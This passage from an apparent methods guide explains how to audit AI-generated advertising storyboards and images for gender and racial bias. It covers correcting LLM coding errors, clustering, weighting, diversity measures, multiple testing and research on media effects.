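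They also adjusted for apparent age, skin lightness, facial fullness, blur and 38 other attributes. This left 77% of the white–Black difference on SCUT and 99% on MEBeauty, but none on SwinFace. The SwinFace result is hard to interpret because the same program supplied both the score and the 38 attributes, so the adjustment may have removed the score's own signal.

All three programs gave their lowest scores to faces generated from prompts for Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian people. But SCUT scored men slightly higher than women, by 0.15 standard deviations, whereas MEBeauty scored women higher by 0.92. An auditor who used only one program would have missed this disagreement about gender.

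### Correcting a share for misclassification

Sensitivity is the share of cases with a feature that the coder records as having it. Specificity is the share of cases without the feature that the coder records as lacking it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 women in the storyboards do housework, and a language model codes each woman for this with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The model finds 180 of the 200, but it also wrongly codes 160 of the other 800 as doing housework, perhaps because they are standing beside a sink. The observed share is 340 out of 1,000, or 34%, although the true share is 20%.

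If the auditor knows both error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the corrected share is (0.34 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70 = 0.20. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by writing the observed share as the sum of true and false positives, then solving for the true share.

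*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that imperfect coders overstate how common rare features are and understate how common frequent ones are. With the error rates above, the switch from overstating to understating comes at a true share of 67%.

Even an accurate classifier can distort an estimated share by more than the difference an auditor wants to detect. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested a gender classifier with about 97% accuracy on faces from an older generator, StyleGAN2. Its estimate of the share of women was off by 5% of the true value, and correcting for its error rates reduced the gap to 0.6%. Some published improvements in fairness had been smaller than 5%.

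Coding errors distort estimates of rare features most. The automated coder in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which decided whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point, had a specificity of 0.968. A coder with that specificity would record a visible disability in 3.2% of storyboards even if none showed one. An auditor checking whether the storyboards leave out disabled people could easily mistake these errors for evidence that they are included.

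### When the coder's errors differ by group

Now suppose the language model codes men with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.95, because it is less likely to mistake a man beside a sink for someone cleaning. If 20% of the men also do housework, the model correctly codes 18% of the men as doing housework and wrongly codes another 4%. It therefore reports housework for 34% of the women and 22% of the men. The coder's errors alone produce this 12-point gap, which would wrongly confirm the auditor's claim of a gap of more than 10 points.

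Correcting both groups with the women's error rates widens the false gap to 17 points, because the men's share becomes (0.22 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or 3%. With the men's own specificity, their share is 0.17 / 0.85, or 20%, and the gap disappears.

Comparisons between models can fail in the same way. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used a language model to judge the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The raw judgments put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. A method that used separate human-checked answers for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points.

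The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09, where random guessing would give 1. The formula divides by this sum minus 1, so when the sum is close to 1, small mistakes in the estimated error rates can change the result greatly. Fiedler recommends reporting this quantity for each model and weakening the claim when it is low or differs between models.

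### Using a validation sample

The auditor has to estimate the model's error rates from a validation sample, a random subset of the outputs that people also code. These people should not see the model's codes. The sample must be large enough to estimate the error rates within each group that the audit compares.

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) acknowledge the weakness of checking only a small sample by hand. They used DeepFace to label 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations, generated by four versions of Stable Diffusion, and it labeled 76.4% of them as men. One of the researchers checked 50 pictures and agreed with 48 of the labels (96%), but the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 99%. Given the overall split, only about 12 of the 50 pictures would have been labeled as women. DeepFace therefore missed 2 of about 14 women if both errors were women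 labeled as men, but none if both were men labeled as women.

Gupta and Brown argue that errors of a believable size couldn't turn an even split into 76%. Their argument is convincing for the overall figure, but less so for the difference between two versions (77% and 81%), since DeepFace may make different errors on each version's pictures.

Prediction-powered inference corrects a share without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. It starts from the model's share in the whole set and adds the average difference between the human and the model codes in the validation sample. If people code 200 of the women and find 40 doing housework where the model finds 68, the difference is −14 percentage points, and 34% becomes 20%. A refined version, PPI++, adds a weight λ:

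estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the whole set − model's share in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple version. PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a useless model coder gets a weight near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human coders.

The table gives 95% margins of error for the invented case. They assume a true share of 20%, a validation sample of 200 independently sampled women, and so many women coded by the model that the share based on its codes has no sampling error.

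| Method | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.80 | Both 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Human codes alone | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Misclassification formula | 7.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 5.6 points | 3.1 points |
| PPI++ | 4.5 points | 2.9 points |

With the weaker coder, the auditor would do better to use human codes alone than to correct the model's codes with the formula. Lee and colleagues show that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the formula can beat human codes alone. Just above that level, it does so only for shares near 50%. None of the seven models they tested as judges of chatbot answers was accurate enough, though one reached the required accuracy on an easier benchmark.

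The formula does have an advantage when rare cases make up a larger share of the human-coded sample than of the full set. It still works in that situation, provided the error rates are the same in both, whereas simple prediction-powered inference would be biased.

Design-based supervised learning handles such samples by weighting them. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each code with

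adjusted code = predicted code + (R / π) × (human code − predicted code)

R is 1 if a person coded the case and 0 if not, and π is the case's probability of entering the validation sample. The predicted code can be the model's code, though Egami and colleagues train a second model to predict the human code from that code and other information.

Suppose a human coder checks one woman in ten. A woman whom the model codes as 1 and the person codes as 0 gets an adjusted code of 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. This value offsets the unchecked wrong codes of nine similar women, though it is meaningless as a description of her. The auditor can average the adjusted codes or use them in a regression that relates housework to gender and product type. The method allows for any pattern of bias in the model, including one that differs by group. It requires only that the auditor knows each case's chance of being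 selected for human coding and that no case had a chance of zero.

Skipping the correction can make results look far more certain than they are. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals based on labels from a coder with 90% accuracy contained the true value only 40% of the time.

The interval also has to account for the similarity between outputs from the same prompt. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* dealt with similarity among comments on the same paper by resampling whole papers 10,000 times. Each time, it drew new values for the coder's sensitivity and specificity and recalculated the corrected share. The storyboard auditor can use the same method, resampling whole prompts instead of papers.

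All these methods treat the human codes as correct, so any error that the people share will remain in the corrected figures.

### How the choice of model and prompt can change a conclusion

An auditor who tries several models and prompts will get several sets of codes, and may be tempted to keep the set with the most interesting result. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of model and prompt can change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 language models and several wordings of each prompt, which gave 13 million codes. They then used the codes to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups and compared the conclusions with those from human codes.

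In 94% of the cases where the human codes showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. In 68% of the cases where the human codes did show a significant difference, at least one combination reversed its direction. Researchers acting in good faith were also at risk, because even the best models in the study led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, more often by missing a real difference than by finding a false one. Results close to the threshold of significance were the least reliable.

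These percentages probably overstate the danger today, because stronger models have since appeared. Baumann and colleagues also count a conclusion as an error whenever it differs from the one based on the human codes, though a second team of people would sometimes have reached a different conclusion too. Their results are consistent with those of Nakamura and colleagues, because a model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make enough errors to change a borderline result.

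In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), several models coded whether a chatbot's answers to patients advised a medical visit, and two of them gave opposite results on the same answers. Olmo's codes showed more such advice for patients who wrote simply and left out details than for those who wrote simply but gave details, while Qwen's showed less.

The auditor should choose the model, prompt and settings before coding the main set, and disclose every combination tried. Any work to improve the prompt should use practice storyboards, because a prompt tuned on the validation sample will seem more accurate than it is. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that companies may change hosted models without notice and withdraw old versions. If the coding takes weeks, the auditor can have the model recode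 a few early storyboards at the end to see whether its codes have changed.

Human codes gave the best protection against false findings in Baumann and colleagues' tests. With 100 human codes alone, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model codes without a correction. Corrections like those of Egami and colleagues brought false positives down to the intended rate, but made researchers miss many more real differences.

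### Which variables to automate

Asking a model which variables it can code well doesn't work. Parikh gave three models the codebook and asked them to rank its 17 codes by how often two readers would agree. Their ranking correlated at only 0.28 with how often people actually agreed, which could easily be chance. Models' performance also varies between variables in the same codebook. In *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), two models rated short clues to pictures, and their exact agreement with a human panel ranged from 55% for how figurative a clue was to 80% for another variable.

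An auditor should therefore use the validation sample to decide, for each variable, whether to automate the coding. A model should code a variable only if people can code it reliably, the validation sample covers every group in the comparison, and the corrected estimate has a smaller margin of error than an estimate from the human codes alone. Otherwise, people should code the variable, even if that means coding fewer outputs.

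Physical measurements, such as the head tilts that Weinmann and colleagues recorded, often pass, and perceived gender is usually easy to code when a picture shows one clear face. Coding attractiveness or age in narrow bands is much riskier. For the storyboards, a language model could probably count the scenes in which each character appears and record who speaks first. Coding whether a character does housework needs separate tests for female and male characters. The four women and four men should still judge whether a correction demeans the person cleaning, because the auditor wants to know how people respond to it.

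## Turning codes into findings

Suppose the coders in the invented storyboard example have finished. Their table has one row for the primary character of each of the 400 storyboards, and 220 of these characters (55%) are women.

The storyboards came from only 80 prompts, five from each, so the 400 characters aren't independent of each other. With the design effect of 3 assumed earlier, the margin of error is 8.4 points and the interval runs from 47% to 63%. The p-value is 0.25, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur 25% of the time if the model's true share were one half, so the share doesn't differ clearly from half. If the auditor treated the characters as independent, the margin would shrink to 4.9 points, the interval from 50.1% to 59.9% would just exclude an even split, and the p-value would fall to 0.046. By the usual 5% rule, the auditor could then announce that the model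 favors women.

The audit hasn't established balance either, since a true share of 60% would fit the data as well as one of 50%. To claim balance, the auditor has to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and show that the whole interval lies within it. With a limit of 10 points either side of 50%, the audit can't claim balance, because the interval extends to 63%.

### Where the characters appear

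The coders also recorded each primary character's main setting.

| Setting | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 154 (70%) | 72 (40%) |
| Store | 44 (20%) | 45 (25%) |
| Workplace | 11 (5%) | 27 (15%) |
| Other | 11 (5%) | 36 (20%) |
| Total | 220 | 180 |

The odds of being at home are the number of characters at home divided by the number elsewhere. They are 154/66, or 2.33, for women and 72/108, or 0.67, for men. Dividing the women's odds by the men's gives an odds ratio of 3.5, where 1 would mean no difference.

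Women are 1.75 times as likely as men to be at home (70% against 40%), not 3.5 times, and men are twice as likely as women to be somewhere else (60% against 30%). The ratio of shares depends on which setting the auditor counts, whereas the odds ratio is 3.5 either way. But many readers will mistake the odds ratio for a ratio of shares, so the auditor should print the percentages beside it.

The auditor can calculate a rough interval from the standard error of the log odds ratio, which is √(1/154 + 1/66 + 1/72 + 1/108), or 0.21. Multiplying by √3 to allow for clustering gives 0.37, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.7 to 7.2. Resampling whole prompts would be more exact but probably wouldn't change the conclusion. Women and men can therefore be nearly equal in number and still differ strongly in where they appear.

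Real advertisements can have the same combination. *Gender representations and portrayal of adults in children's television advertising*, a study of cartoon channels in India, counted 139 men and 133 women among the central figures, a nearly even split. But 48.1% of the women and 11.5% of the men had a dependent role, an odds ratio of about 7. Most of the men (74.8%) were authorities on the product, while most of the women (63.9%) were its users.

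Part of the pattern in the storyboards could come from the products. The auditor drew ten prompts from each of eight product types, two of which, floor cleaner and bathroom spray, are for everyday cleaning. Storyboards for these two types show more women than the others and are set at home more often.

| Prompts | Women at home | Men at home | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning (20) | 70 of 80 (88%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 3.0 |
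| Other (60) | 84 of 140 (60%) | 58 of 160 (36%) | 2.6 |

Both odds ratios are below 3.5, so the mix of products accounts for some of the overall figure but far from all of it. The auditor should report the overall figure to support a claim about what viewers of the whole set would see, and the separate figures to support a claim that the model puts women at home more often than men for the same kind of product.

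### Comparing the odds ratio with television's

Eisend's meta-analysis pooled 64 studies of gender roles in television and radio advertising. According to Matthes and colleagues, it found that the odds of being shown at home were about 3.5 times higher for women than for men. This result alone doesn't show that the storyboards are exactly as stereotyped as advertisements made by people.

But Eisend's figure compares home only with work, while the storyboard figure compares home with all other settings. Calculated Eisend's way, the storyboards' odds ratio is (154/11) / (72/27), or 5.25. This estimate is much less certain because only 38 characters are at a workplace. After adjustment for clustering, its interval runs from about 1.4 to 19, so the auditor can't tell whether the model does better or worse than television.

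Eisend's studies also covered advertisements for all kinds of products, while the storyboards advertise only household products. Women appear more often in advertisements for cleaning products, which are usually set at home, so some of the odds ratio of 3.5 must reflect which products women advertise. Product type can explain less of the odds ratio in the storyboards because their range of products is narrower. A meta-analysis is useful for judging whether an odds ratio is ordinary in size, but not for an exact comparison with human copywriters.

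### Weighting by use

Cleaning prompts are a quarter of the 80 prompts, but suppose they are 60% of the 6,000 requests on file. Women are 80% of the primary characters for cleaning prompts and 47% for the others. The auditor can weight each share by how often customers make that kind of request:

0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 47% = 67%

The margin of error is now about 9 points, so the interval runs from 58% to 76% and excludes an even split. The same 400 codes therefore support two findings. Women are not clearly the majority across the range of products, but they are in the storyboards that customers receive. The same weights raise the odds ratio for home settings from 3.5 to 4.2.

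Both shares are valid. A company that wants to know what its advertisements will look like needs the weighted share. Someone comparing two models may prefer equal weights, because request patterns can change.

Outside auditors, who seldom have the request logs, can still publish the share for each type and let readers apply their own weights. Here the overall share could range from 47%, if no requests are for cleaning products, to 80%, if all of them are.

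In *Structure-Aware Diversity Pursuit as an AI Safety Strategy against Homogenization*, Rios-Sialer (2026) raises a more basic objection, that overall figures "average over a use distribution that no stakeholder actually has". A customer who sells only floor cleaner will see women about 80% of the time, so the overall figure of 67% is of little use to them. The objection is weaker for the company, because its files reflect a use distribution it actually has. It is strongest against statements like "this model is biased toward women" about a chatbot that people use for everything.

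### Skews that cancel

The 47% for the other six product types is also an average, so it can look balanced even if individual types are not. Suppose women are the primary character in 44 of the 50 storyboards for laundry detergent, 4 of the 50 for drain cleaner, and 23 of the 50 for each of the remaining four types. Women are then the primary character in 48% of the detergent and drain cleaner storyboards combined, although hardly anyone would call either set balanced.

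To detect this, the auditor can measure how far each type's share is from half, then average those distances so that opposite skews don't cancel. The distances are 30 points for each of the two cleaning types, 38 for detergent, 42 for drain cleaner and 4 for each of the others. They average 19.5 points, while the overall share is 5 points from half. Some of that average is sampling error, which also doesn't cancel when the auditor ignores its direction. With 50 storyboards per type and a design effect of 3, sampling error alone would produce an average distance of about 10 points even if every true share were half.

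Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator from 2023, often skewed toward women for some prompts and toward men for others. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, used it to make 10,000 pictures for each of 32 professions and eight attributes. Most "beautiful" people, secretaries and nurses were women, and most "intelligent" people, doctors and professors were men. Pooling these prompts would make the model look more balanced than it is on any one of them. AlDahoul and colleagues instead reported the standard deviation of the gender shares. For a set of eight professions and the eight attributes, it was 40.3 for the original model and 2.7 for a version retrained to produce equal shares.

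The Indian advertisements also contain opposite skews. Their central figures are split almost evenly between men and women, but that count includes people who are only heard. Men made up 79 of the 109 voices, and women made up 103 of the 163 visible figures. A viewer would therefore see far more women than men but hear mostly men explaining the products.

### Measuring sameness with entropy

An odds ratio of 3.5 would be the same whether the model confined women to the home or men to places outside it. Media research has produced findings of both kinds. Bellet and Pocchiari studied more than two million American television advertisements from 2010 to 2020 and concluded that men appeared in stereotypical ways twice as often as women (Erasmus School of Economics, *Men are most stereotypically depicted in TV advertisements compared to women*). To find out which group a model confines, the auditor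 has to measure how varied each group's portrayals are.

Entropy measures how evenly cases are spread over categories. If pᵢ is the share in category i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Shannon entropy, H, is 0 when every case falls into one category and largest when all categories are equally common. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of categories, which is easier to interpret. Four equally common settings count as 4, and a single setting counts as 1. In the storyboards, the effective number of settings is 2.4 for women and 3.7 for men, so women appear in less varied settings.

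The auditor should compare entropies only when the categories are the same and the groups are reasonably large. Splitting "home" into kitchen, bathroom and bedroom could raise the women's figure more than the men's, and a group of three people can never have an effective number above 3. Entropy also doesn't show which categories are more common, so a set in which 95% of the engineers are men has the same entropy as one in which 95% are women.

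Low variety isn't always a fault. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that a task's purpose determines whether variation is good or bad, and distinguishes factual accuracy, usefulness to the user, social representation and safety. Every storyboard for bleach should give the same warning about mixing it with other cleaners, but they don't all need to show a young mother pouring it.

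### Faces and sentences that resemble each other

Under entropy, two women in the same category count as identical and two in different categories count as completely different. Similarity measures avoid this by comparing the outputs themselves. Software turns each output into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the auditor calculates the cosine similarity of every pair. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

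AlDahoul and colleagues took 1,000 Stable Diffusion XL pictures for each of six racial groups and calculated each picture's average similarity to the others in its group. Middle Eastern faces were the most alike, with a mean of 0.61, and white faces were the least alike. In a small sample that the researchers checked by eye, all the Middle Eastern men had beards and brown skin. Retraining the model on varied photographs lowered the mean from 0.61 to 0.41 for Middle Eastern faces and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latin American faces.

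These results describe a model that newer generators have replaced, but the method is still useful. Auditors who use it should correct for a possible bias in the embeddings, which came from the researchers' own race classifier. Face software can be worse at telling apart members of groups that were rare in its training data, and it then makes their faces seem more similar than they are. Running real photographs of each group through the same software would show how much of the difference comes from the software. This bias is less likely to explain the fall from 0.61 to 0.41, which compares the same group before and after retraining.

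A similarity score also doesn't show what the pictures have in common. The auditor can learn that from codes for beards, clothing and skin tone, which is a good reason to collect both scores and codes.

A simple measure for text is the share of outputs that use the same template. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) takes the first sentence of 500 texts from each model, replaces names and digits with placeholders, and finds the most common pattern. "Maria wipes the worktop" and "Sarah wipes the worktop" would count as the same opening. The most common pattern made up 13.6% of the texts from the model Qwen3-4B and 20.5% of those from CoSER-Llama-8B. But CoSER-Llama-8B also had more distinct openings, equal to 74% of its number of texts, compared with 57% for Qwen3-4B. A model can use one template often and still vary its other openings, so the two measures may rank models differently.

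The Vendi Score uses the similarity between outputs to estimate the effective number of different outputs in a set. For 400 storyboards, it is 1 if they are all identical and 400 if they have nothing in common. *More Is Not More* (2026) describes it as a measure of spread within one condition, and notes that machine learning has no established measure of how much different conditions complement each other. A score for the whole set can hide repetition within prompts. For example, the model may write five nearly identical storyboards for floor cleaner and five nearly identical but quite different ones for drain cleaner. A customer would find the model repetitive, although the overall score could be respectable. The auditor should therefore calculate the score within prompts as well as across them.

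### A sitcom and a nurse's love story

In Rios-Sialer's framework, entropy and similarity are parts of a broader problem called homogenization, a harmful loss of diversity in what a model generates. The auditor chooses questions that matter in the context and scores every output from 0 to 1 on each question. The average scores for a prompt are the model's default for that prompt. An output's deviance is its distance from that default. Homogenization means that deviance shrinks toward zero and varies little between outputs.

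In Rios-Sialer's sitcom example, the auditor prompts a model for a synopsis about a young professional in New York, and the questions are whether the main character is a man and whether the character is a woman. The auditor can compare the averages with equal shares, or with the split in sitcoms on Netflix. A more lopsided split than Netflix's suggests mode collapse, in which a model overproduces whatever was most common in its training data. The auditor can then replace New York with Madrid, or average over many sitcom prompts and compare the results with those for dramas.

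Most of this is ordinary content analysis in a different vocabulary. Deviance adds information when scores can be fractions. Suppose the score is the woman's share of the housework in a storyboard. A model that always divides the work equally has an average score of 0.5, and so does a model that gives all the work to the woman in half the storyboards and to the man in the other half. The first model's average deviance is 0, and the second's is 0.5. By the framework's definition, the first model is the homogenized one, though many people would prefer its storyboards, and deviance doesn't measure which model is better.

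A later version of the paper, *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, tests the framework on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024. The model wrote 201 very short love stories about a nurse, and three newer models judged each one. On average, they identified the nurse as a woman in 73% of the stories and as a man in 2%. The judges' figures for women ranged from 60% to 86%, because many stories left it unclear which character was the nurse and the judges had to answer "no" when in doubt. Their figures for men never exceeded 2%, although about 13% of American nurses are men. The near-absence of men is therefore a safer finding than any exact share of women.

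None of the 201 stories had a same-sex couple. Rios-Sialer then made the model continue from a fixed opening. When the opening was "At the altar, the nurse and his partner", the judges found a same-sex couple in 20% of the stories on average, compared with only 1% when it was "her partner". The model evidently writes about male and female nurses differently, but the original prompt could not have revealed this because it produced only three or four male nurses.

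### Groups within groups

Intersections such as male nurses in same-sex couples quickly become too small to analyze. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, thirty people classified 100 pictures of a financial manager generated by an older model, Stable Diffusion 2.1. By majority vote, 85 showed white men, 11 white women, 3 non-white men and 1 a non-white woman. A count of 1 in 100 is enough to establish that non-white women are rare, since a true share above about 5% would seldom produce so few, but a single picture is not enough to establish how the model portrays them.

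In the storyboards, two genders, eight product types and seven decades of apparent age make 112 combinations. With 400 primary characters, that is an average of fewer than four per combination. If 9 of 11 women over 60 are at home, the observed share is 82%, but the true share could be from about 50% to 98%, even without clustering. The auditor should choose a few intersections before coding, based on who might be harmed, and publish the counts for the rest without percentages.

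A common mistake is to compare groups by whether each one's result is significant. Suppose the difference in how often women and men appear at home is significant among younger characters but not among older ones. The older group may be too small for a clear result, so this doesn't show that the model treats older women and men more equally. The auditor has to test whether the odds ratios for the two age groups differ, which usually takes far more data than testing either one.

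### Many tests, one plan

A codebook with 20 variables allows 20 tests of whether the model treats women and men differently. If it treated them identically, and the tests were independent, there would still be a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one test was significant at the 5% level. An auditor who reported only that result would be presenting random variation as a difference in treatment.

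Matthes and colleagues tested each country separately, which raises the same problem. If there were no real differences, 13 tests would still produce at least one significant result about half the time, so their finding that men had higher-status work than women only in Japan is weak. Their finding that women were significantly younger than men in seven countries is stronger, because chance alone would produce seven or more significant results in only about one in a million such studies.

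The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but makes real differences easy to miss. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/20, the next with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. The auditor then reports every result up to and including the last one whose p-value is within its limit.

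Suppose the five smallest p-values in the storyboard audit are 0.0006 (for home settings), 0.002, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the other 15 are above 0.05. Without a correction, the auditor would report five differences. Bonferroni's rule keeps two and the Benjamini–Hochberg method keeps four, and both keep the difference in home settings. Benjamini–Hochberg is often the better choice for an audit that screens for problems, since missing a harm may be worse than reporting a false lead that someone can check.

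If the auditor named the main claim in advance, it can be tested at the full 5% significance level, without a correction for the other variables. The claim here was that the shares of women and men doing housework differ by more than 10 points. In the earlier count, the shares were 80% and 40%, a gap of 40 points. Even with a cautious margin of 15 points, which allows for about ten people per prompt, the gap is at least 25 points, so the claim holds.

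Preregistration lets readers check that the auditor named the claim in advance. AlDahoul and colleagues registered their survey experiments on AsPredicted, a website that stores such plans, and an auditor can do the same before generating any outputs. The plan should state the main claim, the unit, the comparison standard, the exclusions, the secondary tests and the correction for them. It should also fix the weights, since weighting alone moved the share of women from 55% to 67%.

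The auditor can still report patterns that nobody predicted, but should label them as exploratory. To test one, the storyboard auditor can write down the new claim, draw 80 more requests from the 5,920 remaining in the files, and check whether the pattern appears again.

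## Judging whether a measured pattern matters to people

Suppose someone at the company in the invented storyboard example accepts that 80% of the women and 40% of the men in the set do housework, and asks whom this hurts. The auditor can't tell from the codes, because even reading all 400 storyboards doesn't show what viewers take from them. The auditor needs evidence about people, which media researchers have been collecting since the 1970s.

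### What heavy viewers believe

Cultivation analysis, the viewer surveys in Gerbner's project, started from clear differences between television and reality. Gerbner and his co-authors give an example in Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects*. In a typical week of programs, at least half of the characters were involved in violence, whereas fewer than 1% of Americans are victims of violent crime in a year. The team used this difference to write a survey question with a "television answer", such as a high estimate of how many people encounter violence in a week. They also asked people how many hours they watched on an average day, and compared heavy viewers with light viewers of similar age, education and income. The difference between the percentages of heavy and light viewers who give the television answer, called the cultivation differential, is typically 5 to 15 points.

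Heavy television viewers' beliefs don't always match the pattern in the programs. Old people were rare on television, and heavy viewers were more likely to think, wrongly, that there were fewer old people than 20 years before. Women were rare too, but heavy viewers didn't underestimate how many women there are. Most groups of heavy viewers did score higher on a scale of sexist attitudes, which Gerbner and his co-authors attribute to the narrow range of roles women had on television. Beliefs may also not affect behavior. Children and adolescents who watched more television had more traditional attitudes about which chores girls and boys should do, but their viewing was unrelated to the chores they did.

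### A correlation of 0.10

A meta-analysis of nearly 50 years of studies on television and gender-role attitudes combined 485 effect sizes from 69 independent samples of 57,542 people. The overall correlation was 0.102 and had not declined over time. The correlation was significantly weaker for attitudes about work and public life, so the research is more relevant to a pattern like the housework in the storyboards than to one about women's jobs. A larger meta-analysis of cultivation research on all topics, with 406 samples, found a similar correlation of 0.107.

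Critics object that a correlation of 0.10 is very small, since it means that viewing accounts for about 1% of the variation in attitudes. If half of the population watched a lot of television and half held traditional views, about 55% of the heavy viewers would hold them, compared with 45% of the light viewers. Gerbner and his co-authors reply that a shift of a few percentage points can decide an election. They add that even light viewers may watch several hours a day and live among people who watch more, so comparing the two groups understates television's effect. The first reply is sound, but the second is hard to test because almost nobody grew up without television.

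The more serious criticism is that something else may cause both the viewing and the beliefs. In 1979 Doob and Macdonald found that heavy viewers in Toronto were more afraid of their surroundings, but viewing no longer predicted fear once the researchers accounted for neighborhood crime levels. Around 1980, Hughes and Hirsch separately reanalyzed the national surveys that Gerbner's team had used. The team had mostly adjusted for one characteristic at a time, such as age or education. When Hughes and Hirsch adjusted for several at once, most of the relationships shrank or disappeared.

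Gerbner's team later adjusted for several characteristics at once. In the meta-analysis on gender roles, the samples that reported partial correlations or regression coefficients, which usually include such adjustments, averaged about 0.07. So other variables seem to explain only part of the association. The true figure may be lower still, because the meta-analysis covered only published papers, and studies that find no association are harder to publish.

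Their other reply was that an average can hide opposite effects, which they called mainstreaming. Among Americans who had not been to college, 53% of both heavy and light viewers saw the world as mean and dangerous. Among those with some college education, 43% of heavy viewers did, compared with 28% of light viewers. Heavy viewers' answers therefore differed less by education than light viewers' did. Gerbner and colleagues had reported a similar result for race in 1980, when heavier viewing went with more mistrust among white people and less among nonwhite people.

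Mainstreaming could be real, but it makes cultivation theory harder to refute, because the theory now allows television viewing to raise mistrust in one group, lower it in another and leave a third unchanged. The evidence for it would be stronger if researchers had predicted the direction of the effect for each group before looking at the data.

Potter (1994), in *Cultivation Theory and Research*, criticizes how researchers measured television viewing. They had always relied on people's own reports and had rarely questioned the same people twice. They also defined heavy viewing differently, with a threshold of three hours a day in one study and four in another. In one study that used both viewing diaries and general questions about viewing habits, the two agreed poorly for every type of program except cartoons. Such random errors usually weaken a correlation, so better measurements might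 have produced a larger one. But surveys taken at a single time can't show whether television makes people fearful or fearful people stay at home and watch television.

Gerbner and his co-authors consider it misleading to ask "which comes first," television viewing or viewers' beliefs, because people are born into a world with television in it. An auditor can't dismiss the question as easily, because a company that changes its model's outputs will change people's beliefs only if the outputs influence those beliefs.

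Experiments address the problem of third variables by randomly assigning what people see. Herrett-Skjellum and Allen (1996), in *Television Programming and Sex Stereotyping*, analyzed experiments and surveys separately and concluded from both that exposure increases acceptance of sexual stereotypes, so third variables are unlikely to explain the whole relationship. But a model's users don't share years of the same material as television viewers did, so the auditor shouldn't treat 0.10 as an estimate of a skewed model's effect on them.

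### Searching for pictures of occupations

Search results are closer to generated pictures than television is, because people ask for both. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, compared Google images with news text for 2,986 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbor". The images associated these categories with one gender more strongly than the text did. The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment to test whether this difference affects what people think.

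The 423 Americans who completed the experiment each rated which gender they associated with 22 occupations, drawn at random from 54, on a scale from −1 for women to 1 for men. Before each rating, one group searched for an image of the occupation and uploaded it, and another did the same with a description in news text. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. The image group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from zero than those of either other group. For "model", the average rating was −0.62 after image searches and −0.32 after text searches.

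The text group's ratings hardly differed from the control group's, so the shift in ratings came from the image searches. But the effect was small for most occupations, and people gave each rating immediately after choosing a picture for that occupation, so they may simply have had the picture in mind.

Participants also took a reaction-time test of how strongly they associated men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group scored higher than the control group, and still did three days later, but its difference from the text group could have been due to chance. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive. An auditor also needs a comparison between a skewed set of images and a balanced one, whereas this experiment compared searching for images with searching for text.

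According to *Representativeness and face-ism*, a 2015 study by Kay found that image search results can shift people's estimates of the gender balance in an occupation by about 7%.

*Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments, each with 600 Americans, that varied the mix of people on magazine covers and film posters. In the first, participants saw eight magazine covers with only white models, eight with a racially diverse set of models, or no covers, then rated how well words such as "beautiful" and "classy" fit each racial group. Across the experiments, the researchers found evidence that inclusive pictures can reduce biases and that uniform ones may reinforce them. These ratings measure opinions just after exposure and don't show what people would do.

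### Eight attractive faces and twelve real candidates

The hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues comes closer to studying a decision. Their audit had found that people rate generated faces as more attractive than photographs, so they tested whether seeing such faces changes how people judge real candidates. They asked 570 American adults to evaluate applicants for a customer service job. Everyone first rated the same four applicants, which showed how strict each person was. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups, and each person rated 20 more profiles.

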